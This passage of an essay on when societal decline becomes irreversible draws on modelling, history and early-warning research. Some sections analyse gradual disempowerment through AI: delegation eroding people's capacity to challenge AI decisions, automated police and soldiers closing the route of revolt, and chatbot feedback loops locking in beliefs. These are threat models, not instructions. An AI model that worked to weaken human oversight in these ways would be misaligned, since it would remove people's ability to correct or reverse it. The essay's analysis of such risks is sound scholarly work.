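In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention keep the public and the government focused on visible emergencies. Agencies that work on prevention lose money and experienced staff. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and they get less practice making those decisions themselves. Beyond the threshold, rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would choose to do it.

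The central equation describes how this capacity changes from year to year:

C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> × (1 − δD<sub>t</sub> − α)

- C is people's capacity to challenge and change what AI systems recommend.
- D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, from 0 to 1.
- δ is the yearly loss from delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8 percent.
- α is the yearly loss from lack of practice, which Sahoo sets at 9 percent. It applies only in years when people do not use their capacity.

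If people delegate completely and do not practise, capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. In Sahoo's simulations, society reaches the threshold after about 18 years without countermeasures. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38 years. A broader programme, which also reserves some decisions for people and limits the influence of money on politics, delays it beyond the period studied.

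Sahoo proposes this threshold but does not measure it, leaving its value for real institutions as a research question. Sahoo says the value would depend on how fast AI improves, how much institutions delegate and which parts of them lose capacity. The figures in years follow from the assumed rates, so halving both rates would roughly double the time needed to reach any given level.

The printed equation also cannot show that a loss is irreversible, because it never lets capacity rise, even if people take back every decision and practise constantly. This assumes irreversibility at every level, not only below the threshold. To find a real threshold, we would need to know how quickly people regain lost skills, what resources they need to do so, and whether they need more as fewer experts remain to teach them.

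The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo draws on studies of outsourcing, institutional memory and individual skills, which may not apply to governments. One work Sahoo cites for the loss of mental skills through disuse is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The mechanism is plausible, since people lose skills they stop using, but the evidence is too weak to treat 18 years as a forecast.

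### Which routes back would have to close

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who claims a loss caused by AI is irreversible must explain why the realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. Bostrom requires the same of claims about a permanent collapse. Delegating decisions to AI does not alone count as permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to challenge the decisions, replace the systems that make them and change the rules.

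Kulveit and colleagues explain well why people might lose influence, but explaining why they could never regain it takes more. At least four routes back would have to close:

| Route back | What could close it |
|---|---|
| Voters pass laws that return decisions to people | Officials and machines no longer carry out such laws |
| People relearn skills and take back the work | Competitors that rely on AI drive them out of business |
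| People strike, disobey or revolt | The state needs neither their labour nor their obedience |
| AI-run institutions break down and need people again | AI systems can repair them, or people can no longer survive without them |

Competition blocks the second route only as long as there are competitors. If every major country agreed to reserve certain work for people, none would lose ground by doing so. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce, but possible as long as governments still answered to their citizens. Lost skills alone would delay recovery but not prevent it, as after a collapse, and in this case people could also learn from the AI systems.

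Unlike the other routes, the route through revolt could be closed by automated police and soldiers without any competition between countries. The possibility of revolt also protects the other routes. A government that needs human soldiers cannot safely ignore an election if the soldiers might side with the voters. Once it no longer needs them, citizens may still vote but have no way to make the government respect the result.

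The order in which a society automates its institutions may therefore matter as much as the speed. Suppose one country automates its factories and offices but keeps human soldiers, police and judges, while another automates its security forces first and leaves most other work to people. Citizens of the first country can still change course if enough of the people who enforce the law agree with them, even though the country may look more dependent on AI because machines produce nearly all its income. Citizens of the second may still have jobs and pay taxes, but they could no longer remove a government that refused to leave. As with the takeover in Kokotajlo's essay, people would notice the loss of control only after it was too late to prevent it.

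## Value drift and the loss of the wish to turn back

Value drift is a gradual change in what a society cares about, for better or worse. If it goes far enough, citizens may not want to reverse a decline because they no longer see it as one, even if they still have votes, loyal soldiers and all the necessary skills.

A society that can still reverse its decline but refuses to has not passed its point of no return. It therefore makes more sense to date that point for a smaller group, the people who still hold the old values. They can teach, argue and vote, and their point of no return is the last time at which any of these efforts would have an acceptable chance of winning over enough of the others.

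### Competition that selects against what we value

Values can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people with different values replace those who held the old ones. Bostrom's "whimper", which he developed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), works this way. He imagines that people can run human minds on computers and copy them. In one scenario, these minds find it cheaper to buy skills than to keep them, so they hire separate modules to do arithmetic, put thoughts into words and make decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they spread, and minds built like ours have less and less to do. The economy could eventually be extremely intelligent but contain nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, which he had already sketched in 2002, minds stay whole, but those that make time for music, jokes or friendship lose out to those that only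 work.

Humans may have evolved some of these pastimes, such as dancing, as displays of ability that take effort and are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this would protect the pastimes, because minds that could show their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting others inspect them, would not need such displays.

He also distinguishes between a group whose share of wealth falls and a group that dies out. Suppose that people who enjoy life own 99 percent of the world's wealth and people who only work own the rest. The first group's wealth grows by 1 percent a year and the second's by 2 percent. After about 466 years, each group owns half. The first group is then about a hundred times richer than it was at the start, so its members may see no reason to worry. After another 466 years, they own only 1 percent. If growth then stops because no unclaimed resources are left, they depend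 on the goodwill of a group that owns nearly everything.

Bostrom concludes that, under some conditions, the only remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could tax activities that win only by sacrificing what we value, and subsidise the rest. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. The decline therefore becomes irreversible when those who care about music and friendship no longer have enough power to set up such an authority. In the example, that is probably closer to year 466 than to year 932, although their wealth is still growing at both dates.

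The argument that competition eliminates values such as a love of music has a gap, because people can care about music without playing it now. Someone who wants music to exist in a thousand years could work and invest as hard as any rival until then, without falling behind. This kind of competition therefore eliminates impatient values more reliably than good ones. But this reply works only if the patient investors still want music after a thousand years of acting as if they did not.

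### When cultures stop competing

The economist Robin Hanson worries that cultures now face too little selection. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. Cultures have no driver, but natural selection kept them on course when there were many different cultures and the badly adapted ones died out. Three hundred years ago, he writes, there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often tested them, and neighbours quickly replaced any that went wrong.

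He argues that every part of this has since changed:

1. Peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites, so there is much less variety.
2. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die, so selection is weaker.
3. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so the conditions that cultures must fit change faster.
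4. People admire activists who change the culture for reasons mostly unrelated to its survival, so it drifts faster.

According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a reconstruction of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, his argument rests on an analogy with biology, where evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. He applies this to norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as the usual age of marriage. Technology and business methods still improve quickly because individuals and firms can vary them on their own.

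Hanson's best evidence is low fertility, which clearly shrinks a culture's population. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and spending on education, but he does not show that drift caused them. He isn't certain how drift happens either, since he allows for both random change and a predictable return to the habits of our foraging ancestors as wealth makes life safer.

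Even if Hanson is right about the cause, the loss he predicts may not be permanent. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of half a million would number 16 billion after 300 years. This is much faster than the seven centuries in Warren's simulations, but fertility in these groups would have to stay high, and in many others it has fallen. Hanson then expects the dominant groups to become rich and peaceful, form a new world culture and drift in their turn. The loss becomes permanent only if something breaks this cycle. On his account, the point of no return would come when no remaining culture is independent enough to replace the dominant one, and it could pass unnoticed if the last such culture simply joined everyone else.

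Bostrom's remedy, a single authority that restrains competition, would remove much of the variety that Hanson wants to restore. Hanson's options include splitting the world into insular groups, which would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease, whose harms he calls severe. Bostrom judges loss by whether the survivors have lives worth living, while Hanson judges it by whether a culture can sustain itself. Hanson replies that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need to have descendants, but this shows only that survival is necessary, not that every culture that survives is good.

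### Whether the change is a loss

A change in values that people with the old values see as a loss may be progress to people with the new ones. Hardly anybody now doubts that abolishing slavery was right, but in 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good". By his standards, abolition was a slow erosion of values that ended in ruin, and it was made worse when nobody was left who wished to undo it. With his values in place of V, Greaves's formula would give a large loss of expected value. So neither the permanence of a change nor the loss of any wish to reverse it shows that the change was bad.

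We might hope that history shows which changes are improvements. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) compares two theories, representing a culture's position on each moral question as a number between −1 and +1. In the first, values wander at random, and no position attracts cultures more than another. In the second, history bends towards justice, so cultures far from the right position should tend to move towards it, and cultures near it should tend to stay.

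We cannot decide between these theories from our own impressions, because we judge the past by present values. Suppose a value moves up or down by 0.1 each century with equal probability. Its typical distance from today's position is 0.1 after one century, 0.2 after four and 0.3 after nine, whether we count backwards or forwards. People who look back will therefore see their ancestors' values approaching their own, even though nothing guided the change. They should also expect their descendants' values to move away. Schwitzgebel suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to look for real trends, though he says it would be difficult to do well.

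The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress*, says that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, democracy and women's suffrage have all moved in the same direction for centuries and in nearly every country. He concludes that people are slowly learning moral truths. Hanson replies that a steady trend is evidence against learning. Somebody who can predict how her opinion will shift should shift it now, so a rational learner's estimates change unpredictably. This objection is weaker for a society than for a single rational learner. If a few people discover something and others copy them slowly, opinion as a whole will show a steady trend.

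Hanson's alternative explanation, that wealth drives the spread of liberal values, is harder to dismiss. Richer countries tend to hold more liberal values, countries become more liberal as they grow richer, and unusually large gains in wealth bring unusually large shifts in values. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas likewise attributes the spread of liberal values to self-interest and to the empathy that prosperous, peaceful societies encourage. He doesn't think either of these tracks moral truth, and he concludes that the convergence on liberal values supports neither side in the dispute over whether moral truths exist.

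If wealth drives values, a decline that made people poor might bring back the values of poor societies, such as the desire to have large families or work hard, and perhaps the acceptance of slavery and conquest. Abolition has already proved less secure than its supporters hoped. Communist and fascist regimes used slave labour on an unprecedented scale in the twentieth century, after most of the world had abolished slavery and serfdom, according to an article on *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a law blog hosted by Reason.

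### Three choices of standard

There are at least three ways to choose the standard for judging a change in values, and each puts the point of no return in a different place:

| Standard | What counts as a loss | Last chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The values people hold now | Any large move away from them | While those who still hold them can persuade the rest |
| The values people would hold after careful reflection | A move away from those values | While people can still reflect freely and act on their conclusions |
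| Several rival sets of values, each with some probability of being right | A change that shuts out a view that might be right | While there is still a workable way back to that view |

The first standard is the easiest to apply, but it gives the wrong answer on abolition. A slaveholder who used it would have counted every gain for the enslaved as a loss. It also implies that our descendants can never improve on our values, which is hard to believe, since every earlier generation seems to us to have been wrong about something important.

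The second standard does better, because Calhoun's position depended partly on false beliefs about the people he enslaved and on a political system in which they could not answer him. Better information and open argument would have weakened it. But nobody can show that every slaveholder would have changed his mind, and people who start from different values may still disagree after careful thought. No society has ever carried out the procedure in full, so its results are unknown, but we can observe whether people are able to reflect at all. A drift that came about through censorship, ignorance or the exclusion of those it harmed is more suspicious than one that survived open criticism.

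The third standard is to keep corrections possible, because we may be wrong. Suppose a future built on the right values is worth 100, one built on the wrong values is worth 0, and a society is 70 percent confident that its new values are better than its old ones. If it makes the new values permanent now, the expected value is 70. If keeping both options open reduces the value of either future by 5 but gives the society a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly later, the expected value is 85. Permanence is the better choice only if the society is more than 85 percent confident in its new values. These figures are invented, and philosophers dispute whether we can compare rival moral theories on one scale, but the example shows why even people who welcome a change might want it to remain reversible.

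An alternative can remain available without anyone practising it. The arguments for slavery are still in libraries, where anyone can examine them. While slavery lasted, however, people lost lives and years that could not be restored. So even a slaveholder with moderate doubts had reason to support abolition, since he was much more likely to be causing an irreparable wrong than preventing one.

This standard also works better for the cases that worry Bostrom and Hanson. We only have to show that a future without music or independent cultures might be worse and that nobody could then go back, not prove that it would be worse. The standard is less helpful when keeping one option open closes another. For example, a government that protects insular groups from outside influence preserves a variety of cultures but may leave some children unable to choose how to live.

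### How long values last

Evidence on whether old values survive comes largely from "persistence studies", in which economists compare places today with the same places centuries ago. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, Christians in many towns, but not all, accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) covers 325 towns where Jews lived both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. About 72 percent had pogroms in 1348–50. In those towns, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as in the others, and the Nazi Party's vote share in 1928 was one and a half times as high.

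The pattern was still a weak guide to any particular town. Attacks took place in only about 20 of the towns in the 1920s, so the sixfold difference rests on few cases. The correlation between medieval and modern attacks was 0.17, so medieval attacks account for about 3 percent of the variation in modern ones. If both kinds of attack measured local attitudes perfectly, and the resemblance faded at a constant rate, it would have halved roughly every nine generations. The attacks are imperfect measures, so the attitudes may have lasted longer.

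Most of these towns were small, and few outsiders moved in. Some held festivals that kept the hatred alive. Deggendorf in Bavaria celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. The hatred was less persistent in cities with a strong tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750. This fits Hanson's claim that contact between cultures reduces their differences, though in this case the result was welcome.

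Some habits of thought also outlast the work that produced them. A plough takes more upper-body strength than a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children, so men did more of the farming where people used ploughs. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this division of labour still affects women. They matched 7,612 language groups to records of how 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally farmed, then estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. They found that women's participation in paid work was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in countries where nobody did, depending on which other factors they accounted for. Average participation among women was about 51 percent.

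Countries that used the plough might already have had unequal attitudes about gender. To check this, Alesina and colleagues also compared places by how well their land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, relative to crops that benefit less, such as millet. The results were consistent. They then studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who grew up under the same laws and in the same economy, people whose ancestors used the plough had less equal views about gender. This suggests that families passed on some of the difference.

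The economist Morgan Kelly questions the statistics behind such work in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). He points out that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases. As a result, two unrelated variables that each change gradually across a map can seem strongly correlated. Kelly examined 27 persistence studies and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial spatial noise. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

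This criticism is a particular problem for the plough study's comparisons between countries, because nearly all of Europe used the plough and most of sub-Saharan Africa did not. The study's comparisons within countries and among immigrants' children are less vulnerable. Neighbouring German towns often differed sharply, which helps Voigtländer and Voth's case, but Nazi support was also concentrated in certain regions. A reader can reasonably believe that some attitudes last for centuries without trusting the exact size or statistical certainty of the published effects.

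Even with perfect statistics, these studies would only compare places with one another, and a ranking can persist while every place changes. Voigtländer and Voth note that attitudes to working women, homosexuality and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s. Women could enter paid work in every country and still do so less often in those with a history of ploughing. The studies are therefore weak evidence that a whole society cannot change course. They suggest that old values can survive in scattered places for a very long time, and the German case suggests that a value can seem dormant and then return when conditions favour it.

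### Feedback between people and chatbots

Those scattered places matter less if everyone consults the same source. Kulveit and colleagues list changes in what people want as one way AI could weaken human influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback loop in which developers train a chatbot on what people believe, the chatbot repeats those beliefs, and people treat its answers as independent confirmation. People would then become more confident, and developers would train the next version on their stronger beliefs.

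In the paper's mathematical model, a group that includes one AI adviser estimates an unknown number from noisy measurements. The people cannot talk to each other, only to the adviser. Whether the feedback dies down or grows depends on

(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>

- N is the number of people plus the adviser.
- λ<sub>1</sub> is how much weight the adviser gives to each person's stated belief.
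- λ<sub>2</sub> is how much weight each person gives to the adviser's belief.

A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as exactly as reliable as its holder claims. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the right number. If it is above 1, they become increasingly confident in a wrong one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that large groups may be in less danger than this suggests, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the number of opinions grows.

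They also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had another copy of the model act as an authority that summarised the group's opinions. On each of four political and social questions, the simulated people started divided and converged near one extreme. But they received no new outside evidence, so the simulation could not show whether facts would have moderated their views.

The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six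 measures of variety pointed downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, not including the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why variety fell after updates. People may also use a chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without their views becoming more alike. Both models date from 2023 and early 2024, when far fewer people relied on such systems.

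Lock-in here means that a false belief is irreversibly entrenched, but the paper's equations imply irreversibility only if trust never changes. Each person in the model keeps a separate record of her own measurements. If people stopped trusting the adviser altogether, they would go back to that record at once and eventually find the right number. If their trust fell to just below the threshold, the error would fade more slowly, and the longer it had built up, the longer it would take to fade. Real people rarely keep their own evidence separate from what others have told them, and those who have become certain of a false belief have little reason to start doubting its source.

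## Whether the point can be recognised, in hindsight or in advance

Historians can judge a past decline more easily than the people who lived through it, because they know how it ended and have less reason to deny the decline. If historians can't agree on when it became irreversible, people living through a new one are unlikely to do better.

### When it became too late for Rome

The western half of the Roman Empire lost its last emperor in 476. The historian Peter Heather (2014) lists ten turning points on the way there, starting in 242 with the rise of a rival Persian superpower. Anyone who picks one of them as the point of no return has to assume something about what Rome could no longer do afterwards:

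| Date | What happened | What Rome could supposedly no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 378 | Goths killed the emperor Valens and two-thirds of his elite field army at Adrianople | Defeat the Goths or absorb them |
| 406 | Alans, Vandals and Sueves crossed the Rhine into Gaul | Fight every hostile group on its territory |
| 439 | The Vandals took Carthage | Pay for a large enough western army |
| 468 | Vandal fireships destroyed an eastern Roman fleet off North Africa | Win back Africa with eastern help |
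| 476 | The general Odovacar deposed the last western emperor | Govern the West at all |

Heather explains the West's last decades mostly in terms of money. Carthage and its surroundings were the richest provinces in the West, and their taxes paid for its remaining armies. In 441, eastern and western forces were gathering in Sicily to retake them when the Huns attacked the Balkans, and Constantinople called its troops home. The West had to accept the loss and a weaker army. The fleet of 468 was "the west's last chance for survival", according to a description of Heather's book on World History Encyclopedia. After its defeat, the other peoples settled on Roman land saw that the western government was powerless and took what territory they could. Heather thinks outsiders brought down an empire that had not been on the brink of social or moral collapse.

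Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), also emphasises that invasions and civil wars damaged the provinces that paid for the army, which left it less able to protect the rest. He thinks the East survived partly through luck, because a narrow stretch of sea kept invaders out of its richest provinces. He doesn't regard the fall of the West as inevitable, which favours a late date for when its decline became irreversible.

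Adrian Goldsworthy starts much earlier in *How Rome Fell* (2009). From the third century on, civil wars were so frequent that emperors worried more about rivals than about governing well. They divided up provinces and armies so that nobody else could become too powerful, which also made it harder to respond to a large invasion. On his account, the invaders of the fifth century attacked an empire that had been weakening for generations. In *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, Heather asks whether the Goths' arrival on the Danube in 376 caused the collapse or resulted from it. If it was a result, we should look for the decisive loss before any date in the table.

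These historians could agree about every battle and still give different dates for when Rome's decline became irreversible, because the date depends on what they think was wrong with Rome. A victory in Africa might have solved a lack of money, but if the problem was generals turning on each other, it might only have given them more to fight over.

The date also depends on who could act. With only its own resources, the western government may have passed its point of no return in 439, but with the eastern emperor's fleet it still had a chance until 468. The earliest date in the table looks weak for a similar reason. Valens ruled the East and lost a mostly eastern army at Adrianople, yet the eastern empire lasted until 1453. According to Bookmate's description of *The Military History of Late Rome 457–518*, the eastern empire prospered even after the disaster of 468.

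Military accounts can also leave out peaceful options. According to Antigone's *When Did the Roman Empire Fall?* (2024), most barbarian groups around the year 400 wanted to live inside the empire, not destroy it. Alaric, whose Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, mainly wanted regular supplies of grain and money for his people and an official command for himself. How long the West could still have saved itself depends partly on whether court politics would have let Roman leaders make and keep such a bargain.

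Whether 468 was the "last chance" depends on what counts as recovery. An eastern army took about a year to reconquer North Africa in 533 and 534, and the East later retook Italy. Carthage could therefore still be retaken 65 years after the defeat of 468, but by then there was no western government left to save. The defeat may have ended any hope of saving that government, but it did not permanently end Roman rule in the West.

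Finally, historians may disagree about how low the chance of survival must fall before decline counts as irreversible. Suppose they all agree on the West's chances, using invented figures: 70 percent after Adrianople, 50 percent after the Rhine crossing in 406, 20 percent after the loss of Carthage in 439, and 2 percent after 468. A historian whose threshold is 60 percent will choose 406, one whose threshold is 30 percent will choose 439, and one whose threshold is 10 percent will choose 468.

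Historians have disagreed for centuries and will probably never settle on one year. There may still have been a point of no return, and some dates for it may be better than others. After 242, Rome still doubled its armed forces and stabilised its eastern frontier. By 476, the government could not pay its last army in Italy. A reasonable range might therefore be 378 to 468, which is short compared with the empire's history but longer than most people's lives.

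Better records would narrow the range somewhat. The New York Sun's *How Could an Empire Fall So Fast?* notes that we have almost no government records, private letters or eyewitness accounts from the period, and that the written sources for 500 years of history would fit on a couple of bookshelves. A modern decline would leave far more evidence. But no archive could show what would have happened if the fleet of 468 had won. Even if we knew the exact year, it would be a point of no return for only one government, since civilization in Europe later recovered.

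### Slower recovery as a warning sign

To recognise the point in advance, people would need something they can measure before it arrives. The most widely studied candidate is critical slowing down, which happens near some kinds of tipping point:

1. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small shock. A village, for example, rebuilds its grain stores after a bad harvest.
2. As pressure pushes the system towards a tipping point, the forces that pull it back become weaker, so it takes longer to return.
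3. New shocks then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. The effects add up, and the fluctuations grow. Researchers measure this as rising variance.
4. Because each disturbance lasts longer, the state of the system in one year becomes more like its state the year before. Researchers measure this as rising lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the previous one.

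The simplest mathematical version has two quantities. Let φ be the fraction of a disturbance that remains one year later, and let s² be the variance of the random shocks that arrive each year. Then

variance = s²/(1 − φ²) and lag-1 autocorrelation = φ

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks stay the same size. As φ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

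The model of grazing land used earlier to explain hysteresis behaves in this way. In that model, green land has a tipping point at a grazing level of G = 5, and x measures the condition of the land. The following table shows what happens to small, random disturbances of constant strength, such as dry years, if herders increase G very slowly:

| Grazing, G | Condition of the land, x | Years for half of a disturbance to fade | Correlation between measurements ten years apart | Typical size of fluctuations |
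|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 12 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 17 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 4.5 | 1.38 | 25 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 4.9 | 1.18 | 60 | 0.89 | 2.3 |

The land's condition worsens by about a third, while it takes five times as long to recover from a dry year. Someone who knew nothing about soil could notice this from a long enough record, so the method is attractive for studying societies, whose workings nobody fully understands.

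Even a perfect warning of this kind would apply only to the tipping point, and the point of no return may come earlier or later.

### Tests on past societies

Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, looked for these signs among early European farmers, who lived between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. There are no population records from that time, so they estimated population from radiocarbon dates. A century with many more dated remains than another probably had more people. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes an earlier study in which researchers collected more than 13,500 such dates and found large swings in population.

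Downey and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation both rose before the collapse in seven of the nine regions they examined. They concluded from simulations that dating errors or uneven preservation were unlikely to have created this pattern.

The warning signs gave little indication of when a collapse would come. Around what is now Paris, the population grew fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years and then crashed about 6,225 years ago. According to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*, warning signs appeared there about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first came about 575 years, or more than twenty generations, before the crash, and the second about 75 years before it.

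According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, populations in most regions grew quickly after farming arrived and then declined within a few hundred years. Anyone who predicted a decline in this period would usually have been right, even without looking for signs. The paper describes repeated booms and busts on top of a rising long-term trend, so these collapses were setbacks.

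Tree rings provide much more precise data. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) studies farming societies in what is now the southwestern United States between about 500 and 1300. Rings in old building timber often show the exact year people cut down a tree, so the number of trees cut each year indicates how much people built. Construction boomed and then fell off several times. The gaps between booms coincided with changes in where people lived and how they built houses and made pottery.

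Scheffer and colleagues suggest that people were losing faith in their way of life. As support weakened, each episode of unrest would have taken longer to fade, and this should have affected how much people built. They tested the idea in three steps:

1. They removed the long-term trend from the construction record of each period.
2. They calculated autocorrelation and variance within a window, usually 60 years long, that they moved forward through the record.
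3. They compared the rise in autocorrelation with the results from 1,000 randomised versions of each record, which had the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations.

Both indicators rose before four of the five transformations. Rises in autocorrelation this strong would appear by chance in about one of every 260 such sets of records (P = 0.0038). Poor harvests don't explain the transformations well, because equally bad years occurred in every period without ending it. Violence also increased towards the end of several periods, according to separate evidence.

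The exception was the most severe case, in the late 1200s, when the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. The indicators showed no clear trend beforehand. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes famine and raids, including a battle that killed at least 40 people at Castle Rock Pueblo. Elsewhere, people burned their own houses and belongings before leaving. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes such as climate and social pressure, though they acknowledge that the record for this period may be too short and noisy to show a trend.

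So the signs appeared before transformations after which people kept farming in the region, but not before the one that emptied it. Pueblo society survived even that, since the people who left settled to the south and southeast.

Another approach is to ask whether states become more fragile as they age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied statistical methods used to study human mortality to premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which contrasts this pattern with human ageing, in which the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. A second database of 291 societies gave similar results, according to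 a summary on the website Resilience.

An earlier study by Arbesman (2011) found that an empire was as likely to fall at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, points out that the study covered only 42 empires, all from before AD 600. Kemp compiled the larger dataset and is one of Scheffer's co-authors.

The larger dataset could be biased too. It counts a society as a state only if its institutions did not depend on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore be missing, which would make young states look safer than they were. The risk to each state might also keep rising after two centuries even though the average risk levels off, because fragile states fall first and leave the sturdier ones behind.

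The end of a state is often much less severe than a collapse. The endings in Kemp's data include coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another and Rome's change from republic to empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes a stricter version that counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years. That is about one generation, so even a state that meets this test may later regain its independence.

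### False alarms and missed collapses

The Neolithic and Pueblo studies chose societies that archaeologists already knew had collapsed or changed radically. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that selecting cases this way can produce false warning signs. They simulated a population that normally returns to a healthy size but tends to die out if bad luck pushes it below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no gradual change was pushing the population towards a tipping point. They then selected 266 simulations in which the population had collapsed by chance. In many of these, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse.

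This happens because a population can collapse by chance only through a run of bad luck. During that run, each measurement is close to the previous one and far from the average, so both indicators rise. A researcher who looked only at the collapses would mistake this rise for a sign of growing fragility, even though the population was no more fragile than before. The randomised records in the Pueblo study don't remove this bias, because they don't have to end in a collapse.

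The name of the fallacy comes from criminal trials. In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested partly on a mathematician's claim that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. Even if that was true, several innocent people in a large population might match, so the chance that a matching person was innocent could be much higher.

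The same confusion can make a warning sign seem much more useful than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 societies are heading for collapse, and that a sign appears in 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. It then appears in 16 societies that will collapse and 98 that won't, so only about 14 percent of the warnings are correct. Yet a historian who studied only the 20 collapses would find the sign in 80 percent of them.

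People could reduce false alarms by waiting for a stronger signal, but then they would miss more real collapses. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings find that even under favourable assumptions, variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable warning signs. Experiments on many copies of the same system avoid the bias that comes from choosing cases because they collapsed, but nobody can do this with world civilization.

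Some collapses give no warning of this kind even in theory. *Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which a system can tip:

- Pressure slowly increases until the old state is no longer stable.
- Conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, although it could have survived the same change if it had come more slowly.
- Random shocks push the system into another state without any lasting change in conditions.

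Critical slowing down can warn of a collapse when pressure increases slowly. A society that could adapt to a warmer climate over five centuries might collapse if the same warming took fifty years, and its fluctuations might not change beforehand. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that collapses caused by random shocks don't give a real warning either.

A slow decline can become permanent in many ways that don't fit this theory. In Jones's model of a shrinking population, income rises smoothly as society passes the boundary, so there are no fluctuations to examine. When people burn the last easily mined coal, their economy may be growing faster than ever. The last viable seed in an unopened store can die without affecting the survivors' daily lives.

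Even when the theory applies, the signs may not help in practice. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honeybee colonies, where researchers can observe both collapses and survivals. Mathematical models of the colonies predicted critical slowing down before a collapse. In simulations, a record of 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, was long enough for all the indicators to reach statistical significance. Beekeepers' records are rarely long and frequent enough. In real hives, the expected temperature trends appeared, but they did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better but still modest predictor.

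That result suggests that ordinary evidence of decline, such as falling harvests or school attendance, might be at least as informative as the statistics of fluctuations. But it comes from a study of beehives, and nobody has made the same comparison for a large sample of societies.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Scientists have much better measurements of the ocean than of ancient societies, but they still disagree about whether those measurements can predict a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth, and many researchers think it has a tipping point.

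In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse. They assumed that it was steadily approaching a tipping point of a standard mathematical type, and extrapolated from changes in the fluctuations of sea surface temperature since 1870. Their central estimate was around 2057, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095.

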